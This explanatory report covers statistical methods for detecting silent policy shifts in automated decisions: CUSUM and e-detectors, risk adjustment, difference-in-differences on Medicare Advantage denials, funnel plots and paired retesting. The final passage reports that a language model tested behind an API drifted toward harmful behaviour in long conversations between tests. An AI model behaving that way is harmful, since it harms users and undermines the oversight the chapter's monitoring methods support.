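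The parties settled in March 2022. In the *Stipulation and Order of Dismissal and Settlement* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York, 2022), ICE agreed not to adopt a no-release policy but did not concede that it had ever had one. For three years, ICE had to give the plaintiffs' lawyers quarterly data on every person covered, including both risk scores, the tool's recommendation, whether the officer and supervisor agreed, the final decision, and the person's charges and convictions. ICE also had to remind officers that release and bond were always available, because the tool could still recommend only detention or referral to a supervisor.

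These data are close to ideal for dating a policy shift, but a protective order keeps them from the public. Under the settlement, ICE can change the tool and must tell the lawyers only when a data field disappears. It could move the threshold between low and medium risk without telling them, and they would have to infer the change from the scores.

In March 2025 the lawyers asked the court to find that ICE had broken the agreement. According to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's summary of their figures, the office released one person and offered bond to nobody between January 2024 and February 2025, a detention rate of 99.8%. Hellerstein ruled in their favour later that year. Newsday reports that 0.8% of cases from the settlement until February 2025 ended in release and 0.4% in bond, and that the judge found the office "has not changed its policies or practices in any measurable way".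 The evidence was the absence of a change point, since ICE had promised to decide differently from March 2022 and the outcome series shows no rise in releases after that date.

The ruling requires ICE to work out a compliance plan with the plaintiffs' lawyers and extends the monitoring by one day for each day of non-compliance, according to The Bronx Defenders' *Federal Judge Orders ICE to Follow the Law*. The Clearinghouse still listed the case as ongoing in July 2026.

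The settlement covers only people whom ICE holds under the law that allows release. The Trump administration has tried to place many more immigrants, including long-term residents, under mandatory detention, a policy that a federal appeals court in New York rejected in a separate case in April 2026 (Montoya-Galvez, 2026, *Appeals court rejects Trump administration's mandatory ICE detention policy*). Wherever ICE applied the policy, it would have removed people from the group used to calculate the settlement's release rate, so later rates would not be comparable with earlier ones.

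## Detecting a change as decisions arrive

A regulator who receives an insurer's decisions every month must decide each time whether to raise an alarm or wait for more evidence. Testing the same series repeatedly increases the chance of a false alarm. Engineers first solved this problem for factory inspection, and statisticians later adapted their solution to monitoring deaths after surgery.

### False alarms from repeated tests

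A single significance test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed. A regulator who tests each month's denial rate separately has a 46% chance (1 − 0.95¹²) of at least one false alarm within a year and a 95% chance within five years.

Testing all the decisions so far, instead of only the latest month's, reduces the risk of a false alarm but does not eliminate it. In *Detection of Data Drift and Outliers Affecting Machine Learning Model Performance*, Ackerman, Farchi and colleagues (2020) simulated series of 100 values with a constant mean and tested the growing sample after every value from the 20th onwards. These 81 overlapping tests gave at least one false alarm in about 23% of the simulations. With 81 independent tests, the figure would be 98.4%.

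A stricter significance level reduces false alarms but makes small shifts very hard to detect. Suppose an insurer decides 250 requests a month and its denial rate rises from 10% to 12.5%. Chance alone moves the monthly rate by about 1.9 points, so a test at the 0.1% level would detect the rise in only about one month in 20. Two years of pooled decisions would leave almost no doubt that the rate had risen. A monitor therefore needs to combine evidence across months.

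### Page's cumulative sum

In 1954 the statistician E. S. Page published a method that does this, now known as CUSUM, for "cumulative sum". The analyst chooses the old denial rate p₀ and a higher rate p₁ that would be worth detecting. Each decision then adds a score, which is the logarithm of how much more probable that decision is at the new rate than at the old one:

score for a denial = ln(p₁ / p₀)

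score for an approval = ln((1 − p₁) / (1 − p₀))

Denials have positive scores and approvals negative ones. The running sum Sₜ never goes below zero:

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + score of case t)

The monitor raises an alarm when the sum reaches a threshold h. The sum falls on average and stays near zero at the old rate, but climbs at the new rate.

Without the reset at zero, a long run of lenient decisions would push the sum far below zero, and it would have to climb back before it could signal a stricter rule. In *Debate*, Steiner and Woodall (2016) compared CUSUM with a popular surgical chart that plots expected minus observed deaths and has no reset. They simulated surgeons whose patients died at the expected rate of 10%, except for six deaths in a row shortly before the hundredth patient. At that patient, the CUSUM was over its limit in every simulation, while the other chart was over its limit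 in only 32%.

Two numbers describe how well a monitor works. The average run length is the average number of cases before a false alarm if the rule never changes. The detection delay is the number of cases between a real change and the alarm. A higher alarm threshold increases both. *E-detectors* (Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo, 2022) proves that a threshold of ln(A) guarantees an average run length of at least A cases.

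### A rise from 10% to 12.5%

If the old denial rate is 10% and the new rate is 12.5%, each denial adds ln(1.25) = 0.2231 to the sum and each approval adds ln(0.875/0.9) = −0.0282, so it takes about eight approvals to offset one denial. The sum falls by an average of 0.0030 per case while the insurer denies 10% of requests, and rises by an average of 0.0032 when it denies 12.5%.

To guarantee an average run length of a million cases, the regulator sets the threshold at ln(1,000,000), or about 13.8. The delay is roughly the threshold divided by the average gain:

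13.8 / 0.00324 ≈ 4,300 cases

Shin and colleagues also give an upper bound that allows for random variation, about 4,900 cases here. An insurer with 1,000 requests a month would take a little over four months to reach 4,300 cases and 83 years to reach a million. UnitedHealthcare decided about 327,000 post-acute requests in 2022, so it would reach 4,300 cases in five days and a million in three years. A threshold that is very cautious for a small insurer can therefore be only moderately cautious for a large one.

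The guarantee is also conservative. A standard approximation suggests that a threshold of about 7.9 would give an average run length of a million cases in this example and reduce the delay to about 2,400 cases. But the approximation assumes that decisions are independent and that the old rate is known and constant, and an insurer could dispute those assumptions.

The size of the shift matters far more than the choice of threshold. The table uses the threshold of 13.8 throughout.

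| New denial rate | Delay if the monitor is tuned to that rate | Delay if the monitor is tuned to 12.5% |
|---|---|---|
| 11% | about 25,600 cases | about 80,000 cases |
| 12.5% | about 4,300 cases | about 4,300 cases |
| 15% | about 1,100 cases | about 1,450 cases |
| 20% | about 310 cases | about 630 cases |

Doubling the shift cuts the delay to a little over a quarter of its length. A monitor tuned to 12.5% still detects larger shifts well but detects smaller ones poorly. If the new rate is below about 11.2%, the monitor's sum keeps falling on average, and only a chance run of denials can trigger an alarm.

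Steiner and Woodall simulated the same rise from 10% to 12.5% in surgical deaths. They report that a hundred patients after the change, a chart tuned to a doubling of the odds of death was over its limit in 12% of simulations, and a chart tuned to the actual rise was over its limit in 15%. A hundred yes/no outcomes contain little evidence about a shift of this size, whatever the method.

### Monthly and yearly totals

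Using monthly totals instead of individual decisions delays detection only slightly. The score for a month is 0.2231 times the number of denials minus 0.0282 times the number of approvals, which equals the sum of the individual scores, but the regulator has to wait until the month ends to calculate it. For the insurer with 1,000 requests a month, a typical alarm would come at the end of the fifth month instead of early in it.

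Using yearly totals delays detection much more. Suppose the stricter rule starts in October. The last three months add about 9.7 to the sum, but the nine months before them subtract about 27.4, so the year ends with the sum at zero. The alarm comes at the end of the following year, 15 months after the change. On these average figures, a change has to start by the end of April to show up in the same year's total, and the delay ranges from 8 to 20 months. Any scheme that uses yearly figures to trigger audits has this weakness, and publishing the figures adds further delay.

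UnitedHealthcare's initial denial rate for inpatient rehabilitation rose from about 55% in 2021 to 71% in 2022. If the rate had risen in a single step and the mix of patients had stayed the same, a CUSUM tuned to the new rate would have needed about 250 requests, or two days of decisions, to detect the increase. The Senate subcommittee published the yearly figures in October 2024.

Few organisations seem to commit to any continuous monitoring. Dolin and colleagues cite a review that found only 9% of AI-based healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration had a plan for surveillance after deployment.

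### Scoring each case against its own expected chance

Like a raw denial rate, a CUSUM of raw decisions can raise an alarm when more costly requests arrive, even if the rule has not changed. Steiner, Cook and colleagues (2000), in *Monitoring surgical performance using risk-adjusted cumulative sum charts*, solved this problem for surgeons, whose patients differ greatly in their risk of death. Their chart compares each outcome with that patient's expected risk. For denials, the expected probability p comes from a model of the old rule, as in indirect standardisation.

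The chart tests whether the odds of denial, p/(1 − p), have been multiplied by some factor R. A common choice is R = 2. The scores are:

score for a denial = ln(R / (1 − p + Rp))

score for an approval = ln(1 / (1 − p + Rp))

With R = 2, the routine and costly requests from the earlier examples have these scores:

| Type of request | Denial rate under the old rule | Score for a denial | Score for an approval |
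|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 5% | +0.64 | −0.05 |
| Costly | 50% | +0.29 | −0.41 |

Denying a routine request is more surprising, so it adds more evidence of a change. Approving a costly request is strong evidence that the old rule still applies.

In those examples, the overall rate rose from 9.5% to 14% either because costly requests became more common or because the system became stricter about them. An unadjusted CUSUM with a baseline of 9.5% gains about 0.006 per case either way and reaches 13.8 after about 2,200 cases. The risk-adjusted sum loses 0.023 per case when only the mix changes, so it stays near zero. When the rule becomes stricter, it gains 0.013 per case and raises an alarm after about 1,100 cases.

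Steiner and colleagues tested their chart on 6,994 heart operations at a British centre between 1992 and 1998. They fitted the risk model to the 2,218 operations from the first two years, which included 143 deaths. The model used the Parsonnet score, a standard measure of risk before heart surgery, and estimated the chance of death at 2.5% for the lowest-risk patients and 86% for the highest-risk case. They ran one chart to detect a doubling of the odds of death and another to detect a halving. With limits of 4.5 and −4, each chart would give a false alarm about once every 9,600 patients, or nine years.

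The trainee surgeons at this centre lost only 2.5% of their patients, and an unadjusted chart made them look much better than their colleagues. But they operated on the easier cases. When serious difficulties arose, a senior surgeon took over and the centre recorded the case under that surgeon's name. The risk score can correct for the easier cases but not for the transfers, which happened after the score was set. Similarly, a monitor that covers only an insurer's software would miss what happens to the requests the software passes to staff.

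### When the risk model is wrong or out of date

Small errors in the predicted chance of denial can greatly delay detection or increase false alarms. Suppose the old rule denies 10% of requests, but the model predicts 11% and the monitor is tuned to detect a rise of one quarter above that prediction. By a standard approximation, a rise to 12.5% would take roughly four times as long to detect as with a correct model. If the model instead predicts 9%, false alarms would occur about every 50,000 cases, although the threshold of 13.8 should keep them at least a million cases apart on average.

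A model can also become inaccurate over time. If new research makes a treatment standard, doctors may send better-supported requests, and the old rule would deny fewer of them. The model's prediction would then be too high, so the insurer could tighten its rule without triggering an alarm. The chart for decreases gives some protection because it signals when denials fall below the prediction, and Steiner and colleagues recommend re-estimating the baseline at that point. But an insurer that tightened its rule as fast as requests improved would trigger neither chart.

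The people being monitored may also influence the model's inputs. The Parsonnet score leaves out lung disease and the technical difficulty of a patient's arteries, partly because surgeons judge these themselves and could exaggerate them, knowingly or not, until their results always looked better than predicted. An insurer that records the complexity of each request could likewise exaggerate it and so raise its own expected number of denials.

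Because the model may omit something important, Steiner and colleagues want an independent clinician to examine the deaths behind every alarm. Similarly, an alarm about denials should lead to a review of case files before anyone accuses the insurer of a policy shift.

### E-detectors

The usual calculation of a CUSUM's average run length assumes that decisions are independent and that the denial rate before the change is constant, but real denial rates vary with seasons and staff. Shin and colleagues' e-detector keeps its guarantee under much weaker assumptions, and they explain the method in terms of gambling.

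A regulator can track the total held by an imaginary gambler who receives one new dollar before each decision and bets it, together with any winnings, that the denial rate has risen. While the old rule applies, the bets are fair or unfavourable, so the gambler's expected total after n decisions is at most the n dollars received. If the regulator raises an alarm when the total reaches $1 million, the average number of decisions before a false alarm, called the average run length, is at least a million. Otherwise the gambler would on average have turned less than $1 million into at least $1 million, which is impossible with such bets.

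For yes/no outcomes, the method requires only that the chance of denial, given everything that came before, never exceeds a stated limit while the old rule applies. The chance can vary in any pattern below that limit, so the threshold of 13.8 in the worked example remains valid if the old rate moves between 7% and 10%. The same threshold works with risk-adjusted scores if the model's estimate of the chance of denial under the old rule is never too low. This is hard to ensure, so a cautious regulator would set the estimates slightly high and accept a longer delay in detecting a change.

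An e-detector also reduces the need to guess the new rate. The average of several e-detectors is an e-detector, so the analyst can run one tuned to 11%, another to 12.5% and others to higher rates, and apply a single threshold to their average.

Shin and colleagues tried this on the wins and losses of the Cleveland Cavaliers, an American basketball team. They assumed a winning chance of at most 49% before any change and looked for a rise to at least 51%. Their average combined 69 e-detectors and guaranteed a run length of at least 1,000 games, or about 12 seasons. It raised an alarm during the 2014–15 season, after the star player LeBron James had returned. Like the chance of a denial, the team's chance of winning varied from case to case for many reasons, but this is a single example, and everyone already knew about the change.

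They also ran a simulation in which the chance of an outcome rose from 50% to 60%, with a target run length of 500 cases. A CUSUM given both rates had a worst average delay of 91.3 cases. The delay was 123.7 cases for a common alternative that estimates the new rate from the data, and the two e-detectors fell in between. Detection without the new rate therefore took only modestly longer.

Even with a long average run length, a false alarm will come eventually. If an alarm is a public accusation, a regulator may prefer to limit the chance of ever raising a false one, for example to 1%. Shin and colleagues show that e-detectors can do this if the gambler's stakes add up to no more than one dollar in total. The detection delay then grows slowly with the time before the change. Sequential audits of gaps between groups use similar bets.

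### Monitors that tolerate a changed case mix

Conformal test martingales extend the betting approach to records with many features. A martingale is, roughly, a gambler's wealth in a fair game. Applied to an insurer's decisions, the method works like this:

1. The analyst trains a model on old decisions to predict the chance of denial.
2. Each new decision gets a strangeness score, such as its distance from the prediction. The denial of a request with a 5% predicted chance of denial scores 0.95.
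3. The analyst calculates the share of earlier cases that were at least as strange. This share is the conformal p-value, and if nothing has changed, it is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. (A random tie-break makes this exact.)
4. The gambler bets on each p-value before seeing it. A bet on low values multiplies the gambler's wealth by 1.4 if the p-value is 0.1 and by 0.6 if it is 0.9.

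If nothing has changed, the chance that the gambler's wealth ever grows a hundredfold is at most 1%. But the ordinary version also raises an alarm when the cases change but the rule stays the same.

Prinster, Han and colleagues (2025), in *WATCH*, remove much of this problem by weighting the earlier cases. If costly requests have become twice as common, each earlier costly request counts for more when the analyst calculates the p-value. The weights come from a classifier, as in case-mix adjustment by reweighting. A separate monitor looks only at the features of the cases. It starts the reweighting when they change and helps to diagnose an alarm:

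| Monitor of features only | Weighted monitor of decisions | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm | No alarm | The cases changed, and the weights corrected for it |
| No alarm | Alarm | The rule changed |
| Alarm | Alarm | The cases changed too much for the weights to correct |

The last diagnosis is doubtful for an insurer. Both monitors can raise an alarm when the case mix and the rule change together, and an analyst using the table would attribute the alarms to the case mix alone. This combination is likely because a stricter rule often changes which requests doctors send. An analyst who sees two alarms should still consider a policy shift and compare denial rates for the kinds of case that appear in both periods.

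Prinster and colleagues tested the method on three standard datasets, with 200 repetitions each. They compared it with a method that tracks how often a model's predictions miss and limits false alarms to the same 1%.

| Dataset | Average delay, weighted method | Average delay, rival method |
|---|---|---|
| Medical spending | 115.8 cases | 536.6 cases |
| Bicycle hire | 190.0 cases | 602.5 cases |
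| Superconductors | 173.2 cases | 802.9 cases |

The ordinary, unweighted version was about as fast as the weighted one, at 114.8 cases on the medical data, so tolerating a changed case mix barely slowed detection. In another test on the medical data, only the mix of people changed, after the 500th of 3,000 cases, and only the ordinary version raised unnecessary alarms. With monitors designed for an average run length of 20,000 cases, the advantage over the rival was much smaller on the medical data, at 102.1 cases against 111.3, and became a slight disadvantage on bicycle hire.

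These delays would not apply to denials. The three datasets have numerical outcomes, which give more information per case than a yes or no, and the simulated changes differed in kind from a 2.5-point rise. For yes/no decisions with known old and new rates, CUSUM has the shortest possible worst-case delay for a given average run length. A more flexible method can need fewer assumptions, but it cannot shorten that delay.

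Prinster and colleagues have also corrected an error in the central theorem of earlier versions of the paper. A counterexample with three observations showed that the p-values could depend on each other. The corrected theorem allows each new case to depend on which cases came before, but not on their order. This condition holds in their experiments. It could fail for an insurer during a flu outbreak, when the latest requests predict the next ones better than older requests do, or when doctors react to the most recent denials.

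*Deciding When to Decide* (Zheng, Wiberg and Zhu, 2026) presents a more recent method, which monitors whether changing conditions have made an unchanged decision unsuitable. Its example is a map of police districts. The old boundaries remain the best ones if demand grows equally everywhere, but not if demand moves to one corner of the city. The method infers from the original map how the planners weighed response times against officers' workloads, estimates the best map for current demand, and raises an alarm when the old map is worse by more than a set tolerance. Applied to an insurer, the method could reveal that a rule has become outdated, but not that the insurer has secretly changed it.

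### Gradual shifts

A CUSUM tuned to a sudden jump takes longer to raise an alarm when an insurer tightens its rule in small steps. Suppose the denial rate climbs steadily from 10% to 12.5% over a year, with 1,000 requests a month. A CUSUM tuned to 12.5% accumulates no evidence of a change, on average, until the rate passes 11.2%, almost six months in. The alarm comes about 13 months after the start, compared with a little over four months for a sudden rise. Adding an e-detector tuned to a smaller rise would shorten the delay.

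The greater danger is that the baseline moves with the shift. If the analyst refits the model every year to the previous year's decisions, an insurer can raise its denial rate by half a percentage point a year, and each year's rise will look small. Steiner and colleagues raise this objection to surgical charts that continually update the expected death rate. *Risk-adjusted observed minus expected cumulative sum (RA O-E CUSUM) chart* instead fits one model for each of seven specialties to a separate set of earlier operations by the same surgeons, from January to October 2022.

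Running both a fixed and a moving baseline makes sense because the fixed one goes out of date and the moving one absorbs slow shifts. An alarm from the fixed baseline alone suggests either a slow shift or an outdated model, and comparing old and new case files can help tell which.

Sometimes there is no reliable baseline. Ackerman and colleagues use the Change Point Model, which doesn't require the old rate to be specified. It splits the record so far into "before" and "after" at every possible point, and repeats this search whenever a new value arrives. The threshold for signalling a change rises over time so that the chance of a false alarm at each step, if none has occurred yet, stays constant. However, a slow shift also contaminates the "before" part, which makes the two parts look more alike.

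### Watching many streams at once

A policy shift may affect only one type of care at one insurer, so a regulator has good reason to monitor each combination separately. Fifty insurers and 20 types of care make 1,000 streams. If each stream receives 1,000 requests a month and has an average run length of a million cases between false alarms, the regulator can expect about one false alarm a month across all streams.

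A higher threshold solves this with a moderately longer delay. By averaging the 1,000 e-detectors, the regulator can guarantee that, on average, at least a million cases pass in every stream before any false alarm. For a shift in one stream, averaging is equivalent to raising that stream's threshold by ln(1,000), from 13.8 to 20.7. The delay in detecting a rise from 10% to 12.5% grows from about 4,300 cases to about 6,400, so detection is about 50% slower with 1,000 streams than with one.

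If every stream changes at once, for example because the insurers all use the same contractor's software, a single CUSUM of all the decisions detects the change far sooner. It still needs about 4,300 cases, but they can come from any stream, so the average is little more than four per stream. It would miss a change confined to one of the 1,000 streams, because decisions from the other 999 would keep lowering the sum. A regulator would need pooled monitors for common changes and separate ones for local changes.

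With so many streams, accepting some false alarms may also be reasonable if most alarms are real. Dolin and colleagues recommend procedures that control the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of alarms that are false. One of them, e-BH, compares how much a gambler would have in each stream after starting with $1 and betting against the old rule. With 1,000 streams and a 10% limit on the false discovery rate, one stream on its own must reach $10,000 to raise an alarm, but if ten streams have each reached $1,000, all ten raise alarms. The limit holds even if the streams are correlated, as they may be when the same hospitals send requests to many insurers.

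## Comparing with deciders and cases that should not have changed

After an alarm about rising denials at one insurer, the cause may turn out to lie outside the company. For example, hospitals everywhere may be sending weaker requests, which would raise denials at other insurers too. An analyst can check for such a cause by comparing against something that should not have changed, such as another insurer that received similar requests under a constant rule, or a fixed set of test cases run through the same system twice.

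### Difference-in-differences

Difference-in-differences subtracts the change at a comparison insurer from the change at the insurer under suspicion. With D for the suspected insurer's denial rate, C for the comparison insurer's, and 0 and 1 for the earlier and later periods:

estimated effect of the shift = (D₁ − D₀) − (C₁ − C₀)

If one insurer's rate rises from 40% to 55% while another's rises from 45% to 50%, the estimate is 15 − 5 = 10 points. The two insurers can start at different rates, but the method assumes that the first insurer's rate would have moved by the same number of points as the second's if its rule had not changed. Economists call this assumption parallel trends.

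Unlike case-mix adjustment, the subtraction also removes the effect of unrecorded changes, as long as they affect both insurers equally. For example, if the pandemic waivers brought in milder cases, hospitals would probably have sent those cases to every insurer.

For each facility type, the table applies the formula to the 2019 and 2022 figures from the U.S. Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations. All numbers are changes in percentage points.

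| Facility type | UnitedHealthcare | CVS | Humana | UnitedHealthcare minus CVS | UnitedHealthcare minus Humana |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled nursing | +11.2 | +0.9 | −0.8 | +10.3 | +12.0 |
| Inpatient rehabilitation | +27.8 | +8.8 | −4.1 | +19.0 | +31.9 |
| Long-term acute care | +30.0 | +10.8 | +4.1 | +19.2 | +25.9 |

UnitedHealthcare's denial rates rose far more than either competitor's in every row. For rehabilitation, CVS's rate rose more than the other competitor's, by 8.8 points. A cause common to CVS and UnitedHealthcare could therefore account for almost a third of UnitedHealthcare's rise, which leaves 19 points to explain.

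The estimates also depend on the baseline year. UnitedHealthcare began moving post-acute care to naviHealth in 2021, so 2020 is the last full year before the change. Measured from 2020, the estimates against CVS are 7.8 points for skilled nursing, 19.4 for rehabilitation and 26.3 for long-term acute care. Against Humana, they are 6.7, 20.6 and 11.3. All twelve estimates across the four comparisons are positive. The rehabilitation estimate is near 20 points in three of the comparisons, while the long-term acute care estimate ranges from 11 to 26.

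Analysts usually test parallel trends by checking whether the two rates moved together before the suspected shift. The Senate figures allow one such check, from 2019 to 2020. Rehabilitation denial rates fell by 1.8 points at UnitedHealthcare and 1.4 at CVS, which supports the assumption. But long-term acute care denial rates fell by 2.8 points at UnitedHealthcare and rose by 4.3 at CVS, which does not. Humana's rates fell by 13.1 points for rehabilitation and 17.4 for long-term acute care, so its trend that year was clearly different.

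Assuming parallel trends in percentage points can also be unreasonable when the starting rates are far apart. In 2019 UnitedHealthcare denied 1.4% of skilled nursing requests and CVS denied 18.8%. If a common cause had doubled the odds of denial at both, UnitedHealthcare's rate would have risen by 1.4 points and CVS's by 12.8, and the formula would have shown a large relative easing at UnitedHealthcare. The conclusion also holds when the calculation is repeated with odds. Between 2019 and 2022, UnitedHealthcare's odds of denial grew 9.6 times as much as CVS's for skilled nursing, 2.3 times as much for rehabilitation and 2.7 times as much for long-term acute care.

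### Comparison insurers that changed their own rules

Neither CVS nor Humana is a fully reliable comparison for UnitedHealthcare. In April 2021 CVS began using an artificial intelligence programme to cut its spending on skilled nursing facilities, and late that year Humana trained its reviewers on long-term acute care requests. If either insurer tightened its own rule, subtracting its change understates UnitedHealthcare's shift. If part of Humana's easing early in the pandemic lasted into 2022, the comparison with Humana overstates the shift.

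Humana had also used naviHealth as a contractor since 2017. Comparing the two companies might indicate what happened when UnitedHealthcare handed its requests to naviHealth, but it would cancel out any change that naviHealth made for both clients at once. Humana's skilled nursing denial rate of 6.3% in 2022 suggests that hiring naviHealth does not by itself lead to steeply rising denials, but this inference is weak because it is unclear how much of Humana's post-acute care naviHealth managed.

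The most basic problem is that the comparison covers only three companies. Each decided thousands of requests, so chance variation between requests hardly matters. But companies also change their denial rates for ordinary reasons, and two comparison insurers are too few to show how large those changes usually are. If all three companies were equally likely to have the largest rise, UnitedHealthcare would have it one time in three. Its lead in all three facility types is weaker evidence than three independent results would be, because the same management and contractor may have caused all three. With figures from 50 insurers, a regulator could see how often a rate moves by 20 points in three years.

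Request-level data would allow a closer match. Large hospitals send requests to several insurers, so an analyst could compare how different insurers decided requests from the same hospital in the same month, which would hold local coding habits roughly constant. One insurer's shift can still affect the others' denial rates. If UnitedHealthcare becomes stricter and a hospital responds by documenting every patient more fully, CVS will receive better-documented requests and may deny fewer of them.

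### Funnel plots

When many insurers report, the lowest and highest rates often belong to the smallest ones, because a few decisions can move their rates a long way. In 2005 the statistician David Spiegelhalter recommended funnel plots as an alternative to ranking hospitals. Each organisation appears as a point, with its number of cases on the horizontal axis and its rate on the vertical axis. Curved lines mark the range that chance could produce:

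limits = p ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n)

Here p is the target rate, usually the average across all organisations, and n is the number of cases. A z of 1.96 gives limits that contain 95% of organisations if they differ only by chance, and 3.09 gives 99.8%. The limits narrow as n grows, which gives the plot its funnel shape.

A federal comparison of insurers provides suitable figures. The inspector general's office at the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS OIG) collected the requests that 19 Medicare Advantage insurers received in June 2024. Its report is *The Three Largest Medicare Advantage Organizations Denied Requests for Long-Term Acute Care* (2026). According to Dehoff (2026), in *OIG Report Highlights Concerns With IRF Denials, Overturns by Medicare Advantage Plans*, the office reviewed about 3,200 requests for long-term acute care hospitals and 19,400 for inpatient rehabilitation,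 from companies with 86% of all Medicare Advantage members. The denial rates for the three largest insurers and the rest come from Fierce Healthcare's *OIG*, and the overall rates come from KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026).

| Insurer | Long-term acute care | Inpatient rehabilitation |
|---|---|---|
| CVS (Aetna) | 80% | 51% |
| Humana | 72% | 54% |
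| UnitedHealthcare | 71% | 66% |
| The other 16 | 42% | 41% |
| All 19 | 65% | 54% |

Given these averages, the overall rate can be 65% only if the three largest insurers received about 60% to 80% of the long-term acute care requests. The other 16 therefore averaged roughly 40 to 80 requests each, so few that chance alone could easily move an insurer's rate by ten points.

One of the 16, Highmark Health, denied 73% of its long-term acute care requests, a higher rate than UnitedHealthcare or Humana. But TechTarget's *Top Medicare Advantage plans deny up to 80% of rehab requests* reports that it received only 63. With the overall rate of 65% as the target, the 95% limits for 63 requests run from 53% to 77%, so Highmark's rate is unremarkable. With the other insurers' 42% as the target, even the upper 99.8% limit is only 61%, and Highmark is a clear outlier. The overall rate is a poor target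 here because three companies supply most of the requests behind it, so an analyst checking whether those companies are unusual would be comparing them largely with themselves.

At the other extreme, the Medicare Rights Center's *Largest MA Organizations Have Disproportionate Denial Rates for Some Post-Acute Care* reports the lowest rates for UPMC Health System, which denied 8% of long-term acute care requests, and Healthfirst, which denied 4% of rehabilitation requests. Even if UPMC had received only 30 requests, chance would be very unlikely to explain the gap between its 8% and the typical 42%.

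### Overdispersion

These rates differ far more than the funnel formula allows. UnitedHealthcare averaged about 3,900 rehabilitation requests a month in 2022. If it received that many in June 2024, the standard error around the overall rate of 54% is 0.8 points, and its rate of 66% is 15 standard errors above the overall rate. But with thousands of requests, even a modest difference in patients or paperwork puts an insurer outside the limits. Statisticians call such excess variation overdispersion. The simple limits test only whether all the insurers have exactly the same underlying rate, which is of little interest.

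Spiegelhalter described two corrections. In the first, the analyst measures each organisation's distance from the target in standard errors and averages the squares of these distances to get a factor φ. If only chance is at work, φ is about 1. Otherwise the analyst widens the limits by a factor of √φ. UnitedHealthcare's 15 standard errors would shrink to 3 if φ were 25, and to 1.5 if φ were 100. Before averaging, the analyst pulls the most extreme distances in towards the rest, so that true outliers don't widen their own limits.

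The second correction adds a fixed amount of variation, τ², to represent ordinary differences between organisations:

limits = p ± z × √(τ² + p(1 − p)/n)

These limits never narrow to zero width, however many cases an organisation has. This seems more realistic for large insurers, since a bigger company has less random variation but its patients aren't necessarily more typical.

Both corrections treat the usual spread between insurers as normal. If half the industry denied care improperly, the limits would widen enough to include the worst companies. A funnel plot is useful for deciding whose case files to read first, but an insurer inside the limits may still be breaking coverage rules.

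HHS OIG could not determine whether the denials in its study were appropriate, and it plans to examine a sample of case files. The insurers' lobby group AHIP objected that the figures leave out context such as missing documentation. Missing documentation could explain part of the spread among insurers if some count an incomplete request as a denial and others ask for the missing pages first.

Contractors may explain another part of the difference in denial rates. According to Becker's *Feds shed light on Medicare Advantage post-acute care denials*, naviHealth processed more than a third of the requests and denied 73% of those for long-term acute care and 68% of those for rehabilitation. Denial rates were lower for requests that insurers handled themselves or gave to other contractors. Insurers might send naviHealth their weaker requests, but the gap is a good reason to record which contractor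 decided each one. A regulator could then compare naviHealth's clients with other insurers before and after a suspected change in naviHealth's software.

### High rates and rising rates

A high denial rate is not evidence of a silent policy shift, because the insurer may have applied the same strict rule for years or may receive weaker requests than its competitors. An insurer whose denial rate rises from very low to average has changed a great deal but does not stand out from its competitors.

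In 2022, for example, UnitedHealthcare denied 12.6% of skilled nursing requests and CVS denied 19.7%, so CVS would have stood out in a comparison for that year alone. But CVS's rate had barely changed since 2019, while UnitedHealthcare's had risen from 1.4%. A companion study, HHS OIG's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026), found that 19 insurers together denied 12% of skilled nursing requests in June 2024, with individual rates from 0.4% to 23%. UnitedHealthcare's 2022 rate would have looked ordinary among them.

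Comparing the Senate's figures for 2022 with the June 2024 rates gives a rough idea of what changed. For long-term acute care, UnitedHealthcare's denial rate fell from 83.7% to 71%, while Humana's rose from 61.4% to 72% and CVS's from 72.5% to 80%. UnitedHealthcare went from the highest rate of the three to the lowest. For rehabilitation, its rate fell from 71.4% to 66%, while the other two insurers' rates rose by about 3 points each.

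Federal rules that took effect in 2024 allow an insurer to deny post-acute care in a particular setting only if the patient does not meet traditional Medicare's criteria for it. The rules covered all three companies, so they cannot easily explain by themselves why one rate fell while two rose. UnitedHealthcare may have eased its rule, or its earlier rule may have been further outside the new limits. The comparison is also between a single month and a full year, and the two investigations may have counted partial denials or withdrawn requests differently. The comparison is a reason to ask the companies for the figures in between.

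### Sending the same cases again

Comparing insurers always leaves some doubt about whether their cases were alike. A tester can remove that doubt by sending identical applications to the same system on two different dates. Discrimination researchers use a related method called paired testing, in which two applicants who differ in a single trait apply for the same job or flat.

Suppose a tester submits 200 requests in January and the same 200 in July. The system approves 150 both times and denies 30 both times. It switches from approval to denial on 18 and from denial to approval on 2, so the denial rate rises from 16% to 24%. If an analyst treated the two batches as unrelated samples, the probability of a difference at least this large by chance would be about 4.6%, which is weak evidence of a policy change.

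Of the 200 requests, the paired analysis uses only the 20 whose results changed. If the rule is the same in both months, a request is as likely to change in one direction as in the other, and the chance of a split at least as uneven as 18 to 2 is about 0.04%. This is McNemar's test, published in 1947, and it needs no case-mix adjustment.

If a system is deterministic, a single changed answer to a repeated question proves that something in the system has changed. But human reviewers and many AI systems sometimes give different answers to the same question. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* measured this for two versions of OpenAI's language models, which gave different answers on 2.8% and 7.0% of repeated questions. At the higher rate, 200 repeated requests would produce about 14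 changed answers even if the rule had not changed.

Testers should therefore send each case more than once on the same day to measure this background rate. They can then also detect a shift that leaves the totals unchanged. If 20 requests changed from approval to denial and 20 changed the other way, the denial rate would stay the same, so aggregate denial rates could not reveal the shift, but the 40 changes would be far more than 14.

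### Changed models behind an interface

Researchers have developed repeated testing furthest for large language models, which companies rent out through an application programming interface (API). A customer sends text and receives text back without seeing which model produced it. An early study, *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), put the same questions to the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84% to 51%, while GPT-3.5 improved at this task.

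Those versions had different dates, so users could tell that an update had happened. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* describes a later case in which researchers tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under a model name that the provider can redirect to updated versions. By the second test, the balance between harmful and helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed.

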